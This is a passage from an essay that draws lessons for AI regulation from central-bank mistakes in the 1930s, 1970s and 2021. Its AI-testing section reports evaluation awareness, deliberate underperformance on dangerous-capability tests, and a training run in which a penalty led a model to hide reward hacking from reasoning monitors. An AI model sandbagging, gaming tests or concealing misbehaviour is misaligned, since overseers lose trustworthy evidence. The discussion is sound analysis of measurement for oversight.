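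Several mistakes pushed the estimate in the same direction. Statisticians underestimated how much the economy was producing, which may account for as much as 5 points of the error in 1975. After two decades of exceptional growth, officials assumed in 1970 that potential output would grow by 4.3% a year, but actual growth from 1970 to 1998 averaged 2.8%. They also put the natural rate of unemployment at 4%, while later estimates put it at about 6%. By the rule of thumb economists used then, that 2-point difference alone would lead officials to overstate spare capacity by about 6 points.

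Few people could have spotted this error at the time, because researchers' results largely agreed even though they were wrong. Peter Clark, whose work led to a major revision of the official figures in 1977, wrote that researchers had disagreed about methods between 1964 and 1974 but hardly at all about the results.

The minutes of an August 1970 meeting show how the estimates were used in the Federal Reserve's policy debate. Inflation was still above 4%, and the policy committee was evenly split at one point over whether to ease further. One governor argued for easing because forecasts implied spare capacity of 5.5% to 6% by the following spring, which he called "not satisfactory as a goal of policy". The committee eased, but said it still wanted to reduce inflation.

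The Taylor rule shows how much inflation such an error can produce. Inflation settles at a steady rate only when the interest rate is neutral, which in the rule means 2 plus inflation, so the other two terms, for the inflation gap and the output gap, must cancel out. If the true output gap is zero but the central bank keeps measuring it as −6, they cancel only when inflation is 6 points above its 2% target. Inflation therefore settles at 8% while the bank believes it is following a sound rule.

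Some of the people involved later accepted much of this account. Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve for most of the decade, named the rise in the natural rate and the slowdown in productivity as major causes. Herbert Stein, who served on President Nixon's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), called the belief in a 4% natural rate "the most serious error of the Nixon CEA".

### Other explanations of the inflation

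Thomas Sargent attributes high inflation to the Federal Reserve's wrong beliefs about what its policy did. *Avoiding Nash Inflation* (Tetlow and von zur Muehlen, 2003) describes and extends his account. When inflation is low, the data seem to show that a little more of it would reduce unemployment. The central bank tries this, people come to expect higher inflation, and the benefit disappears while the inflation remains. In this account, a perfect measure of spare capacity would not have prevented the inflation.

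Orphanides points out that Burns and Stein had stopped believing in a lasting trade-off by the end of the 1960s. That weakens Sargent's explanation, though two men's views don't show what the whole committee believed. Tetlow and von zur Muehlen found that general-purpose caution was little help against this kind of mistake. In their simulations, allowing for uncertainty in Brainard's way made almost no difference, and guarding against every possible model error made the bouts of inflation worse. The bank did better only when it guarded against errors in the right part of its model.

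Others blame bad luck, meaning shocks that raised inflation and made it painful to bring down. The energy crisis of 1973–74 was such a shock, and it also made spare capacity harder to judge. But inflation was already above 4% in 1970, so the crisis can't explain how the problem began.

Political pressure is another possible explanation, since White House recordings show Nixon urging Burns to keep monetary policy loose before the 1972 election. But elections are not an input to the Taylor rule, and with the figures available at the time it gives much the same interest rates as the Fed set. Politics could have affected those figures, because the president's own advisers estimated potential output, but Clark's remark suggests that independent researchers would have produced similar estimates.

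These causes could all have contributed, and Orphanides doesn't calculate how much inflation each one caused. But his evidence shows that a well-meaning committee with a respected formula could have made nearly the same decisions. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake without being lax or captured by industry.

### Responding to what is well measured

Milton Friedman warned from the 1940s on that central banks lacked the information to fine-tune the economy, and he wanted them only to keep the money supply growing at a constant rate. *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (Orphanides and Williams, 2002) proposes a less drastic remedy, in which the central bank keeps responding to the economy, but only to things it can measure well.

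Even with hindsight, estimates of the natural rate of unemployment have a margin of uncertainty 2 to 4 points wide. It is much easier to see whether unemployment has gone up or down. Their rule is therefore

change in interest rate = *a* × (inflation − target) − *b* × (change in unemployment)

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that the bank chooses. The natural rate doesn't appear, so a wrong estimate of it can't affect the decision. Under a version of the Taylor rule that uses unemployment, a bank that believed in a natural rate of 4% when it was really 6% would set its interest rate 2 points too low for as long as the belief lasted.

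Using changes in a measurement removes any constant error, just as a bathroom scale that always reads 3 kilos too low still shows correctly how much weight someone has gained. Changes alone would never correct a bad starting point, but responding to inflation does, because the central bank keeps raising its interest rate until inflation is back at the target, whatever it believes about spare capacity.

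Orphanides and Williams conclude that such a rule could have produced considerably better results in the 1970s. They also find that a bank loses much more by underestimating its measurement errors than by overestimating them, so it should act as if its uncertainty were greater than it thinks. This finding comes from their model of the US economy and doesn't hold for every problem. In the earlier example with two variances of 25, a regulator that estimated the test's error variance at a fifth of its true value would have the same expected loss, about 18, as one that estimated it at five times its true value.

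Simple rules of this type also work well when it is unclear which model is correct. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules Under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 1998) tested them in four models of the economy. A rule designed for one model did nearly as well as possible in the other three, while more complicated rules typically did badly outside the model they were designed for.

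*Enhancing resilience with natural growth targeting* (Orphanides, 2024) describes a newer version, in which the bank compares the forecast growth of national income in dollars with a natural growth rate, which is the 2% inflation target plus the growth of potential output. Each quarter, the bank changes its interest rate in proportion to the difference. The bank still has to estimate the growth of potential output, but a mistake does less damage. If it assumed 4.3% growth, as officials did in 1970, and true growth was 2.8%, inflation would settle at 3.5%, instead of the 8% in the Taylor rule example. Orphanides argues that this rule would have made the Federal Reserve tighten policy in 2021, when it kept interest rates near zero as inflation rose.

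Garga and colleagues point out that rules based on changes tend to do badly when the outlook shifts quickly, because they tie each interest rate closely to the last one. This drawback matters for AI, where the outlook can shift within months.

An AI regulator could apply the same idea by watching the harm that remains. Suppose it raises strictness each year by a quarter of the unwanted risk it observes. With *k* = 2, the risk halves each year, from 10 to 5 to 2.5. The regulator never needs to estimate *x*, and it doesn't need to know *k* exactly either. If *k* is 1, the remaining risk shrinks by a quarter each year, and if *k* is 3, by three quarters. But somebody has to measure the remaining harm accurately, and society has to be able to bear that harm in the meantime. AI regulators have nothing comparable to the new price figures that central banks get every month.

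### Do AI tests measure the right thing?

Regulators' measurements of AI are mostly tests of the models. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, warn that a model's behaviour in tests may differ significantly from its behaviour in use. As companies and their systems learn what evaluators look for, models can get better at the tests without becoming safer or more reliable. Central bankers know a similar idea as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control.

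A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, can also become less reliable over time. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores can't rise much further, so a regulator watching the scores would miss later improvements. If the questions end up in the training data, scores rise without any gain in ability.

*Evaluation awareness* is a newer problem. A model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently. It might behave better than it would in use, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. It might behave worse if it treats the situation as fiction in which nobody gets hurt. A regulator therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a fixed amount to every measurement. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance within its assessment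 of chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

Sometimes the right test doesn't exist yet. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, that Google's earlier model Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark for that ability came later. The ability matters because people who monitor AI systems often read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

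### When a penalty hides the problem

Google's report also describes a training run in which a penalty damaged the measurement. The penalty was for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by altering a test instead of fixing a faulty program. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning.

According to the passage that Cheng quotes, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

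In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. This was one small run and not part of any released model, so the percentages may not carry over to larger runs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

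Rules for companies could have the same effect. Suppose each unit of strictness removes 1 unit of risk and hides another. The reading falls by 2 for each unit of strictness, as in the baseline example, so the regulator sets a strictness of 5. The reading drops to zero, but 5 units of unwanted risk remain. Watching changes in the reading doesn't help, because the rule itself makes the error grow. In the 1970s, by contrast, the Federal Reserve's decisions did little to cause the errors in its figures.

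One safeguard is to keep some indicators free of penalties, as Google does with written reasoning. If a law fined companies for every incident they reported, they would have a reason to report fewer. Lawmakers could avoid this by fining companies only for concealing incidents, but officials would then have to leave some reported incidents unpunished.

### Which indicators could trigger a rule?

Accounting scholars Esmer and Ozel (2026) argue that politicians in Washington should agree on how to measure AI's harms before deciding whether to slow AI down. In *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, published by the Wharton School, they call for a standardised and independently verified system to track those harms. Standard definitions would let officials compare harms across companies and years, and independent checks would make it harder for a company to leave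 out its worst cases.

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, warns that a basic measurement problem threatens the new incident-reporting laws. A count of incidents means little without a denominator, such as how often people used the system. If incidents double while use triples, the rate per use falls by a third. A new reporting duty can also make the count jump even if nothing has become more dangerous.

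Verified harm figures could work well for fraud or bad medical advice, which happen often enough to be counted and do limited damage each time. For a rare catastrophe, such figures come too late, so the regulator has to rely on tests run beforehand and needs to know which results to trust.

A test that finds a dangerous ability is usually better evidence than one that finds nothing, because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one it lacks. Suppose 20% of new models are dangerous, and a test flags 60% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. A flag raises the chance of danger from 20% to 75%, and a pass lowers it to about 10%. If models learn to hide the ability and the test catches only 30% of the dangerous ones, a flag still means a 60% chance of danger, but a pass lowers the chance only from 20% to about 16%.

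A regulator could therefore tighten a rule automatically when a test raises a flag, but should require more evidence than a passed test before relaxing one. The table applies similar reasoning to other indicators.

| Indicator | How it can mislead | What it could reasonably trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Misses gains in ability from other sources | Registration and testing |
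| Test that finds a dangerous ability | Leaked questions can inflate the result | A stricter rule |
| Test that finds no dangerous ability | The model may hide the ability, or the test may miss it | A looser rule only with other evidence |
| Worrying statements in written reasoning | Penalties can make them disappear | An investigation |
| Number of reported incidents | Depends on use and on willingness to report | An investigation |
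| Verified harm relative to use | Arrives late and misses rare disasters | Tighter or looser rules for common harms |

Computing power is in the table because officials can measure it fairly precisely, much as they can count the unemployed. But a precise figure is useful only if it stays related to the risk. Computing power is good enough for deciding which models to examine more closely, where a mistake means some paperwork for a company, but it is much less suitable for deciding which models to ban.

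## When have central banks made a crisis worse by doing too little?

In the 1970s the Federal Reserve acted on wrong figures. In the early 1930s, however, it could see hundreds of banks failing and still did little to help them. In 2021 it saw consumer prices rising at 5% a year but left interest rates near zero until the following March. Economists have unusually good evidence that restraint did harm in the 1930s, but they still disagree about 2021.

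### How a bank run spreads

A bank lends out most of the money that people deposit, so it can't repay everyone at once. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $90 million and holds $20 million in cash and $80 million in loans, which leaves its owners $10 million of capital. If frightened customers withdraw $40 million, the bank can pay half in cash but has to sell loans to raise the other $20 million. If a hurried sale brings only 60 cents on the dollar, it has to sell about $33 million of loans, and the loss of about $13 million more than wipes out its capital. The bank was sound before the run, but the run makes it insolvent and so justifies the customers' fear.

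A central bank can prevent this by lending the bank the $20 million and taking some of its loans as security. The bank then keeps its loans and its capital. Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, recommended such lending in 1873, and economists call a central bank that provides it a *lender of last resort*.

Without such a lender, one bank's trouble spreads to others. Forced sales push down the price of the loans and bonds that other banks hold, which reduces their capital. In 1930 small banks also kept most of their reserves on deposit at larger ones. According to Richardson's *Banking Panics of 1930-31*, a country bank that needed cash might find its city bank facing many such requests at once, and some of the reserves were only cheques in the mail that two banks were both counting.

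Runs also shrink the money stock, which consists of cash and bank deposits. Suppose banks need $1 in reserves for every $10 of deposits and have none to spare. If a customer withdraws $1 and keeps it at home, the banks must reduce deposits by $10 in all, unless the central bank supplies new reserves.

### The panics of 1930 to 1933

By the autumn of 1930, the United States had been in recession for fifteen months, about the average length of the previous three recessions, and many people expected a recovery. On 7 November the Bank of Tennessee closed after the leaders of its parent company, Caldwell and Company, lost heavily in the securities markets. Hundreds of other banks suspended operations within weeks. More panics followed in 1931 and early 1933, until the new president, Franklin Roosevelt, shut every bank that March and promised to let only the healthy ones reopen.

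The money stock fell by more than a third between August 1929 and March 1933, according to the introduction to *The Great Contraction, 1929–33* (Friedman and Schwartz, 1965). *The Most Dangerous Idea in Federal Reserve History* (Romer and Romer, 2012) puts the fall at 26%. More than 9,000 banks suspended operations from 1930 through 1933. At the bottom of the Depression, one person was out of work for every three who had a job.

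Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz argued that the Federal Reserve could have prevented the fall in the money stock and chose not to. In their chapter *Bank Failures* (1965), they estimated the direct losses from four years of bank failures at about $2.5 billion, small beside the $85 billion that American shares lost over the same period. They thought the failures mattered mainly because they reduced the money stock.

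In *Why Was Monetary Policy So Inept?* (1965), Friedman and Schwartz also reject the explanation that officials lacked the necessary knowledge. They point out that the Federal Reserve had bought more than $500 million of government securities in the recession of 1923–24 and more than $400 million in that of 1926–27. By the autumn of 1930, the recession that began in 1929 was already more severe than either, but the Federal Reserve had added less than $500 million to its holdings, mostly just after the stock market crash. Friedman and Schwartz blame a loss of leadership. Benjamin Strong, the forceful head of the New York Fed, died in October 1928, and in March 1930 the committee that decided on purchases grew from five regional governors to twelve, which they think made it easier to agree to do nothing. Their record of the purchases is solid, but nobody can test their belief that Strong would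 have stopped the panic.

Canada's experience is hard to reconcile with the view that the Depression was mainly due to bank failures. No Canadian bank failed, and Canada's money stock fell by only 13%, yet its national income in current prices fell by 49%, against 53% in the United States. Friedman and Schwartz reply that Canada kept its exchange rate fixed to the US dollar until September 1931, so its prices and incomes had to follow American ones down. That is plausible, but if they are right, we can't infer from Canada what would have happened if American banks had survived.

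Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, argued in *Non-Monetary Effects of the Financial Crisis* (1983) that the bank failures also made credit scarcer and more expensive. Small towns depended on a few local banks, whose managers knew which farmers and shopkeepers could be trusted with a loan. When those banks closed, the towns lost that knowledge. According to Bernanke's Nobel lecture, *Banking, Credit, and Economic Fluctuations* (2022), the surviving banks feared runs and called in loans when they could, so lending fell from 85 cents per dollar of deposits in 1929 to 58 cents in January 1933.

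Bernanke and Harold James found that, among 24 countries, those with banking crises had sharper falls in output, after allowing for how long each stayed on the gold standard. Later research with local records supports Bernanke. Lee and Mezzanotti, for example, found that where banks got into trouble, industries that relied on outside finance lost more jobs than others in the same city. Bernanke concedes that money and credit fell together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Whether the fall in money or the fall in credit did more harm, a central bank that kept sound banks open would have reduced the damage.

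### One state, two policies

Other economists thought the banks failed because borrowers couldn't repay, so emergency loans would have done little good. We can't tell from national figures who was right, because the economy, the banks and the Federal Reserve's policy all affected each other. In *Monetary Intervention Mitigated Banking Panics during the Great Depression*, Richardson and Troost (2009) found a place where banks faced different Federal Reserve policies under otherwise similar conditions.

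The Federal Reserve has twelve regional banks, which at that time decided for themselves how freely to lend. The border between the Atlanta and St. Louis districts ran through the middle of Mississippi. Banks on both sides operated under the same state laws and examiners, and the counties near the border had similar populations, wages and dependence on cotton.

The Atlanta Fed followed Bagehot's advice. *Arresting Banking Panics* describes how it stopped a panic in 1929 by rushing currency to Tampa, where depositors were running on banks after fruit flies had ruined Florida's citrus growers. The St. Louis Fed followed the real-bills doctrine, which held that credit should shrink in a recession because businesses need less of it. It also demanded $2 of a bank's most liquid assets as security for every $1 it lent. Mississippi was a small and remote part of both districts, so neither Fed had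 chosen its policy with the state in mind, which makes the comparison close to an experiment.

In the three weeks after Caldwell's collapse, the Atlanta Fed's loans to its member banks rose by $2.8 million across its district, while the St. Louis Fed's fell by $2.1 million. The panic reached Mississippi on 19 December, although no bank in the state had ties to Caldwell. The table shows the share of Mississippi's banks that suspended operations each July-to-June year.

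| Year | Atlanta's half | St. Louis's half |
|---|---|---|
| 1929–30 | 7.1% | 3.0% |
| 1930–31 | 14.2% | 39.5% |
| 1931–32 | 14.9% | 11.8% |
| 1932–33 | 7.5% | 7.9% |

In the year of the panic, banks in the St. Louis half were nearly three times as likely to suspend as those in the Atlanta half. Some reopened, but 18.6% of banks in the St. Louis half closed for good, compared with 7.1% in the Atlanta half. Banks on the St. Louis side had done better the year before, so its economy probably wasn't weaker. In July 1931 the St. Louis Fed eased its collateral requirements and began to lend more, and the large gap disappeared.

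Richardson and Troost found the same pattern among banks within 50 miles of the border and among banks older than the Federal Reserve. They estimate that about 1.7 of every 1,000 Mississippi banks failed on an average day of the panic, and that 2.4 would have failed without Atlanta's policy. Any other explanation would need a shock that hit the northern half, stopped at the border, lasted about ten weeks and went unmentioned in every newspaper and official report they read.

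Many of the banks that the St. Louis Fed let close were worth saving. Examiners had judged the assets to be good at 37 of the 67 banks that suspended on its side during the panic, but at only 3 of the 12 on Atlanta's side. Receivers on the St. Louis side also had more loans to sell at once, and they lost money by selling in a hurry, as in the example above. After the first sales, the remaining assets brought in about 80% of what examiners had estimated, compared with 99% on Atlanta's side.

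The effect on trade is less certain, because the figures cover only 1929 and 1933, and much else changed between those years. Over that period, the number of wholesale firms fell by 35% in the St. Louis half and by 18% in the Atlanta half. Across the state's counties, each dollar of lending lost when a bank closed for good in the panic was associated with a fall of about $4 a year in wholesale trade. That size is plausible because a three-month loan can finance four rounds of purchases a year.

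The Mississippi comparison covered only one farming state in one panic. *Monetary Intervention Really Did Mitigate Banking Panics During the Great Depression* (Jalil, 2012) extended it to the whole border of the Atlanta district and found that emergency lending reduced bank suspensions by 32% to 48%, which makes it unlikely that the Mississippi result was a fluke.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) conclude in *Bank Failures* that, historically, runs seldom destroyed strong banks and usually brought down ones that were already insolvent. If so, a government should rely more on bank capital and supervision than on emergency lending. Correia and colleagues note an exception in the Great Depression, when bank examiners often blamed runs for bank failures.

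Mississippi's records fit both views. Receivers recovered about 70 cents per dollar of assets from banks that failed in the panic, compared with 52 cents from earlier failures. So these banks were healthier than those that had failed earlier, but the average bank's capital was only 11% to 14% of its assets, and a 30% loss would have wiped that out. Nobody can tell how much of that loss came from bad loans and how much from the closures themselves.

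The experiment shows that lending would have saved many banks, but not that it would have prevented the Depression. According to the encyclopedia article *Banking Panics (1930–1933)*, four of the twelve districts accounted for 80% of the suspensions in the first panic, and most scholars in the early 2000s saw no perceptible effect from it on the national economy. Richardson and Troost think that stopping the first panic could have changed the course of the Depression, but they rely on other economists' models for this.

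### Why doing little looked prudent

In the summer of 1930, the New York Fed proposed to expand the money supply, and most of the other regional banks objected. According to Romer and Romer, policy already seemed to them as loose as it could usefully be, because interest rates were low, commercial banks had spare reserves and few were borrowing from the Federal Reserve. Many officials also believed that the downturn was a consequence of the excesses of the 1920s, which one of them called "an economic debauch". They expected that cheaper money would do little for business, might revive speculation and would leave the Federal Reserve less room to act later.

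The low interest rates were misleading because prices were falling. Someone who borrows $100 at 2% has to repay $102 after a year, but if prices have dropped by 10%, that $102 buys as much as $113 did at the time of the loan. Bernanke notes that few people in the early 1930s had expected such deflation, so it ruined many borrowers who had taken on reasonable debts.

Federal Reserve officials also saw the failing banks as someone else's responsibility, and many blamed the failures on bad management. More than 80% of the banks that failed in late 1930 did not belong to the Federal Reserve System and couldn't borrow from it directly. The Atlanta Fed got around this legal obstacle by encouraging its member banks to pass on money they borrowed from it to smaller banks.

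The gold standard was a more serious constraint. The government had promised to exchange dollars for gold at a fixed price, so the Federal Reserve risked losing gold if it created too much money. Countries that left the gold standard by 1931 recovered sooner than those that stayed, which suggests that the constraint did great harm. But it did not yet stop the Federal Reserve from acting in late 1930, because the United States had large gold stocks and more gold was arriving. Fear of losing gold began to strongly influence the Federal Reserve's decisions only in the autumn of 1931.

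In the spring of 1932, under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve finally bought securities on a large scale. It soon stopped because it saw no quick improvement. George Harrison, Strong's successor in New York, said it was best "not to use our ammunition" until success was more likely.

### The inflation of 2021 and 2022

Ninety years later, the Federal Reserve waited again, this time while prices were rising. The table shows twelve-month consumer price inflation and the Federal Reserve's target interest rate range at the end of each month.

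| Month | Inflation | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 1.4% | 0–0.25% |
| May 2021 | 5.0% | 0–0.25% |
| December 2021 | 7.0% | 0–0.25% |
| March 2022 | 8.5% | 0.25–0.5% |
| June 2022 | 9.1% | 1.5–1.75% |
| December 2022 | 6.5% | 4.25–4.5% |
| June 2023 | 3.0% | 5–5.25% |

In April 2021 the Federal Reserve attributed the rise in inflation largely to "transitory" factors. This was a reasonable guess, because pandemic shortages had pushed up the prices of cars and some other goods, people's long-term expectations of inflation were stable, and the country still had millions fewer jobs than before the pandemic. In August its chairman, Jerome Powell, warned that raising rates in response to temporary inflation would reduce employment and take effect only after the inflation had passed.

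Federal Reserve officials knew that prices were rising quickly, but not how long this would last. In June 2021 their median forecast for inflation in 2022 was 2.1%, measured by the index they use for their 2% target. Actual inflation by that measure was nearly 6%.

Powell stopped calling inflation "transitory" at the end of November 2021, but the Federal Reserve did not raise interest rates until three and a half months later. It had constrained itself. In September 2020, after a decade of mostly too-low inflation, it had promised to keep rates near zero until the economy reached full employment and inflation was on course to exceed 2% for some time. It also wanted to finish its bond purchases before raising rates, and it began reducing them from $120 billion a month only in November 2021.

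### Did the delay matter?

Critics argue that the Federal Reserve could have raised rates more gradually if it had started earlier. It raised them by 5.25 percentage points in sixteen months. The increases reduced the value of bonds that banks already held and contributed to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. The growth rule that Orphanides proposed would have called for higher rates in 2021, and Brandao-Marques and colleagues' advice to presume that inflation will persist also supports acting earlier.

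However, Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard estimated in 2023 that most of the early surge in US inflation came from energy prices, food prices and shortages, which higher interest rates can't fix, and that the overheated job market mattered only later. Brazil's central bank started raising rates in March 2021 and the Bank of England in December, both before the Federal Reserve, but inflation still peaked at about 12% in Brazil and 11% in Britain. This comparison is rough because both countries had problems of their own.

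If interest rates take at least a year to affect inflation, as the San Francisco Fed estimates, raising them in September 2021 would also have done little before inflation peaked in June 2022. It might have brought inflation down sooner afterwards.

Romer and Romer (2023), in *Does Monetary Policy Matter?*, studied past decisions to tighten policy and expected the tightening of 2022 to reduce both output and inflation substantially in 2023 and 2024. Inflation fell, but output grew by nearly 3% in each year, although it might have grown faster without the tightening. With no recession, it is hard to argue that the delay in tightening made inflation much more painful to bring down. But many people's wages had fallen behind prices in the meantime, a loss that growth figures don't capture.

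In August 2025 the Federal Reserve completed a review of its strategy and dropped the plan to let inflation exceed its target after a period below it. Powell said that a moderate, deliberate overshoot had proved irrelevant because the inflation that came was neither moderate nor deliberate. The review didn't establish how much harm the delay in raising interest rates had done. No part of the United States had higher rates in 2021, so economists have no comparison like the one in Mississippi and must rely on models that differ on how much supply contributed to the inflation.

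### Was uncertainty the reason?

Unlike Brainard's policymaker, who holds back because of doubt about what a tool will do, many officials in 1930 were too confident that easier money would achieve almost nothing and do some harm.

Someone who wrongly believes that a tool is nearly useless has reason to use it more as they become less sure of that belief. Suppose that a regulator faces an unwanted risk of 10 and that a rule of strictness *r* imposes a burden of *r*². A regulator certain that each unit of strictness removes 2 units of risk would choose a strictness of 4. One certain that it removes only 0.2 would choose 1.9, and if the true figure were 2, more than 6 units of risk would remain. A regulator who gave equal chances to an effect of 0 and an effect of 2 would choose 3.3.

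In 2021 central bank officials were unsure how long inflation would last. Such uncertainty usually favours a somewhat stronger response, but they acted mainly on their central forecast and on a promise made in different circumstances. Uncertainty made waiting easier to defend, but it was not a good reason to keep rates near zero.

The two problems also grew differently. Each bank failure in 1930 gave depositors another reason to run. The Federal Reserve's inaction also led to more inaction because, as Friedman and Schwartz observe, officials who had failed to act preferred to believe that they lacked the power. Inflation in 2021 also reinforced itself somewhat, since an unchanged interest rate became cheaper for borrowers as inflation rose, and wages began to catch up with prices. But long-term expectations of inflation hardly moved, and inflation fell from 9.1% to 3.0% in a year.

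Suppose a regulator faces 10 units of unwanted risk, and each unit of strictness in its rule removes 2 of them. Acting immediately requires a strictness of 5. If the regulator waits two years and the risk grows by half each year, the risk reaches 22.5 units and requires a strictness of 11.25. If the risk halves each year instead, a strictness of 1.25 is enough. The bank runs resembled the growing risk. Most of the inflation of 2021 and 2022 resembled the shrinking risk, although it took much longer to shrink than the Federal Reserve had expected.

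## When have central banks made a crisis worse by tightening?

Early action helps when a problem is growing, but a central bank can misjudge which problem is growing. In the episodes below, officials tightened policy against a danger that did not appear, or that mattered less than the one they were making worse. The table shows how much each central bank tightened and when it began to ease.

| Central bank | Dates | Tightening | First step back |
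|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | October 1931 | New York lending rate from 1.5% to 3.5% | February 1932 |
| Federal Reserve | August 1936 to May 1937 | Banks' required reserves doubled | April 1938 |
| European Central Bank | July 2008 | Main rate from 4% to 4.25% | October 2008 |
| Riksbank (Sweden) | July 2010 to July 2011 | Main rate from 0.25% to 2% | December 2011 |
| European Central Bank | April and July 2011 | Main rate from 1% to 1.5% | November 2011 |

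### Defending gold in 1931

Britain abandoned the gold standard in September 1931. Foreign investors feared that the United States would be next and exchanged their dollars for gold, while American depositors were taking cash out of their banks. The New York Fed raised the rate it charged banks for loans by 2 percentage points in about a week. Higher rates gave investors a reason to stay in dollars, and the loss of gold soon eased. But the increase also made borrowing more expensive for banks in the middle of a run.

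Bank failures rose from 305 in September to 522 in October, according to *The United States Financial Crisis of 1931*, and the broad money supply shrank by 12% in the second half of the year. In dollars, it lost more than it had in the previous two years. The panic began before the rate went up, so the rate increase can't account for all of this.

Officials knew they were putting gold first. Friedman and Schwartz write in *The Great Contraction* that almost everyone in the Federal Reserve supported the measures, because they and the wider public cared more about the gold standard than about domestic stability. Bagehot advised central banks losing gold and facing a bank run to charge a high rate but lend freely at that rate. The Federal Reserve followed only the first half of this advice, raising rates too forcefully and buying too few securities. Federal Reserve History's *Banking Panics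 of 1931-33* recounts that it raised rates without buying significantly more securities, and did the same in February 1933.

### Insurance against inflation in 1936

By 1936 the American economy was recovering, and gold arriving from abroad had left banks with far more reserves than the law required. Federal Reserve officials worried that banks would one day lend out the excess and set off inflation, though that hadn't happened yet. They raised reserve requirements, which the economist Charles Calomiris has called an "insurance policy against inflation", in a passage quoted in Uneasy Money's *Raising Reserve Requirements* (2012).

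A 1935 law gave the Federal Reserve the power to change banks' reserve requirements, and it doubled them in three steps, in August 1936, March 1937 and May 1937. *Did Doubling Reserve Requirements Cause the 1937-38 Recession?* (Calomiris, Mason and Wheelock, 2023) argues that the Federal Reserve had few alternatives. Its securities were worth too little for their sale to absorb banks' excess reserves, and banks borrowed so little from it that a higher lending rate would hardly have affected them.

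Officials did check whether the measure was safe. In January 1937 their staff calculated that all but 61 member banks could meet the next increase just by moving money they kept at other banks. Those 61 held about a fifth of member banks' assets, but they had government bonds to sell. In their memo, the staff gave "definite assurance" that the increase would "not arrest recovery". Their main worry was that some rural banks might leave the Federal Reserve System.

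A severe recession began in May 1937, the month of the last increase. Over the following year, output fell by about a tenth and industrial production by about a third.

### Were the reserves really idle?

Suppose a bank has $100 million in deposits and must hold $10 million in reserves, but holds $25 million. When the requirement doubles to $20 million, the bank still complies, and its excess reserves fall from $15 million to $5 million. If it had no use for the excess, nothing else changes.

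Friedman and Schwartz thought banks wanted reserves beyond the legal requirement because the panics of 1930 to 1933 had taught them not to count on the Federal Reserve in a run. Required reserves offer little protection, since a bank that pays them out breaks the rule. Suppose a bank has $25 million in reserves and must hold $20 million. If it wants $15 million to spare, it needs another $10 million, which it can raise by collecting old loans without making new ones. If thousands of banks do this, money and credit shrink, even though every bank already had enough reserves to satisfy the law.

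An AI regulator could misread spare capacity in the same way. Suppose a company gives ten security engineers little routine work so that they are free when something goes wrong. If a new documentation duty fills their time, the company has to hire more engineers, take some from other work, or respond more slowly to the next break-in, even though the duty seems to add very little burden.

### A test on individual banks

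The requirements applied only to banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System. If Friedman and Schwartz were right, member banks should have cut their lending compared with similar non-member banks. Calomiris and colleagues tested this by pairing members with non-members. In the strictest sample, which had 28 pairs, the two banks in each pair were from the same town and had assets within 40% of each other. The broadest sample had 107 pairs.

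From the end of 1935 to the end of 1937, members' loans grew slightly faster than non-members' in two of the three samples. In the third, members' loans grew by 9.4% and non-members' by 10.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More formal tests also showed no effect on lending.

The likely explanation is that most banks had other assets they could sell or withdraw quickly. Suppose the bank in the example also has $30 million in government bonds and deposits at other banks. It can move $10 million of this into reserves without cutting its loans. Its spare liquid assets then fall from $45 million to $35 million, which is proportionally a much smaller loss than the fall from $15 million to $5 million in excess reserves alone. On this view, the banks did want a buffer, but the Federal Reserve had taken only a modest part of it.

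Banks with fewer excess reserves than their circumstances seemed to call for lent less, but banks with plenty lent more and made up for it. A bank whose margin of excess reserves was one standard deviation above average increased its loans by only about 2 percentage points more than an average bank, when typical growth was 11%.

The test has weaknesses, some of which its designers acknowledge. It compares so few pairs that it could miss a moderate effect. It also leaves out the twelve cities with a Federal Reserve Bank, including New York, where banks added $643 million to their reserves in the year to June 1937. A separate study of New York State by Park and Van Horn partly makes up for this omission and also finds no cut in lending. More fundamentally, comparing members with non-members can't detect harm that reached both. If the announcements made businesses expect falling prices and invest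 less, for instance, both kinds of bank would have lost borrowers.

### What else changed before the recession

Until December 1936, the Treasury's gold purchases added to banks' reserves. The Treasury then began to *sterilise* incoming gold by paying for it with borrowed money, and reserves grew much more slowly. Friedman and Schwartz themselves considered this as important as the reserve requirements, according to The National Interest's *The New Deal and Recovery*, and several later economists consider it more important.

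The government was also tightening its budget. It paid war veterans a large bonus in 1936 but not in 1937, when it started collecting payroll taxes for Social Security. Other economists blame a new tax on companies' undistributed profits, problems in the car industry, or official statements that led people to expect deflation.

Friedman and Schwartz's account is still the most widely accepted, but the bank-level evidence makes it unlikely that higher reserve requirements caused the recession by reducing bank loans. Monetary policy may still have been a cause, because sterilisation remains a strong candidate, and nobody has settled how much each cause contributed. Calomiris and colleagues also call the increases "fundamentally sound" given the constraints on the Federal Reserve, but their evidence on lending doesn't establish that. The increases may have done harm in other ways, and the inflation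 they were meant to prevent never came.

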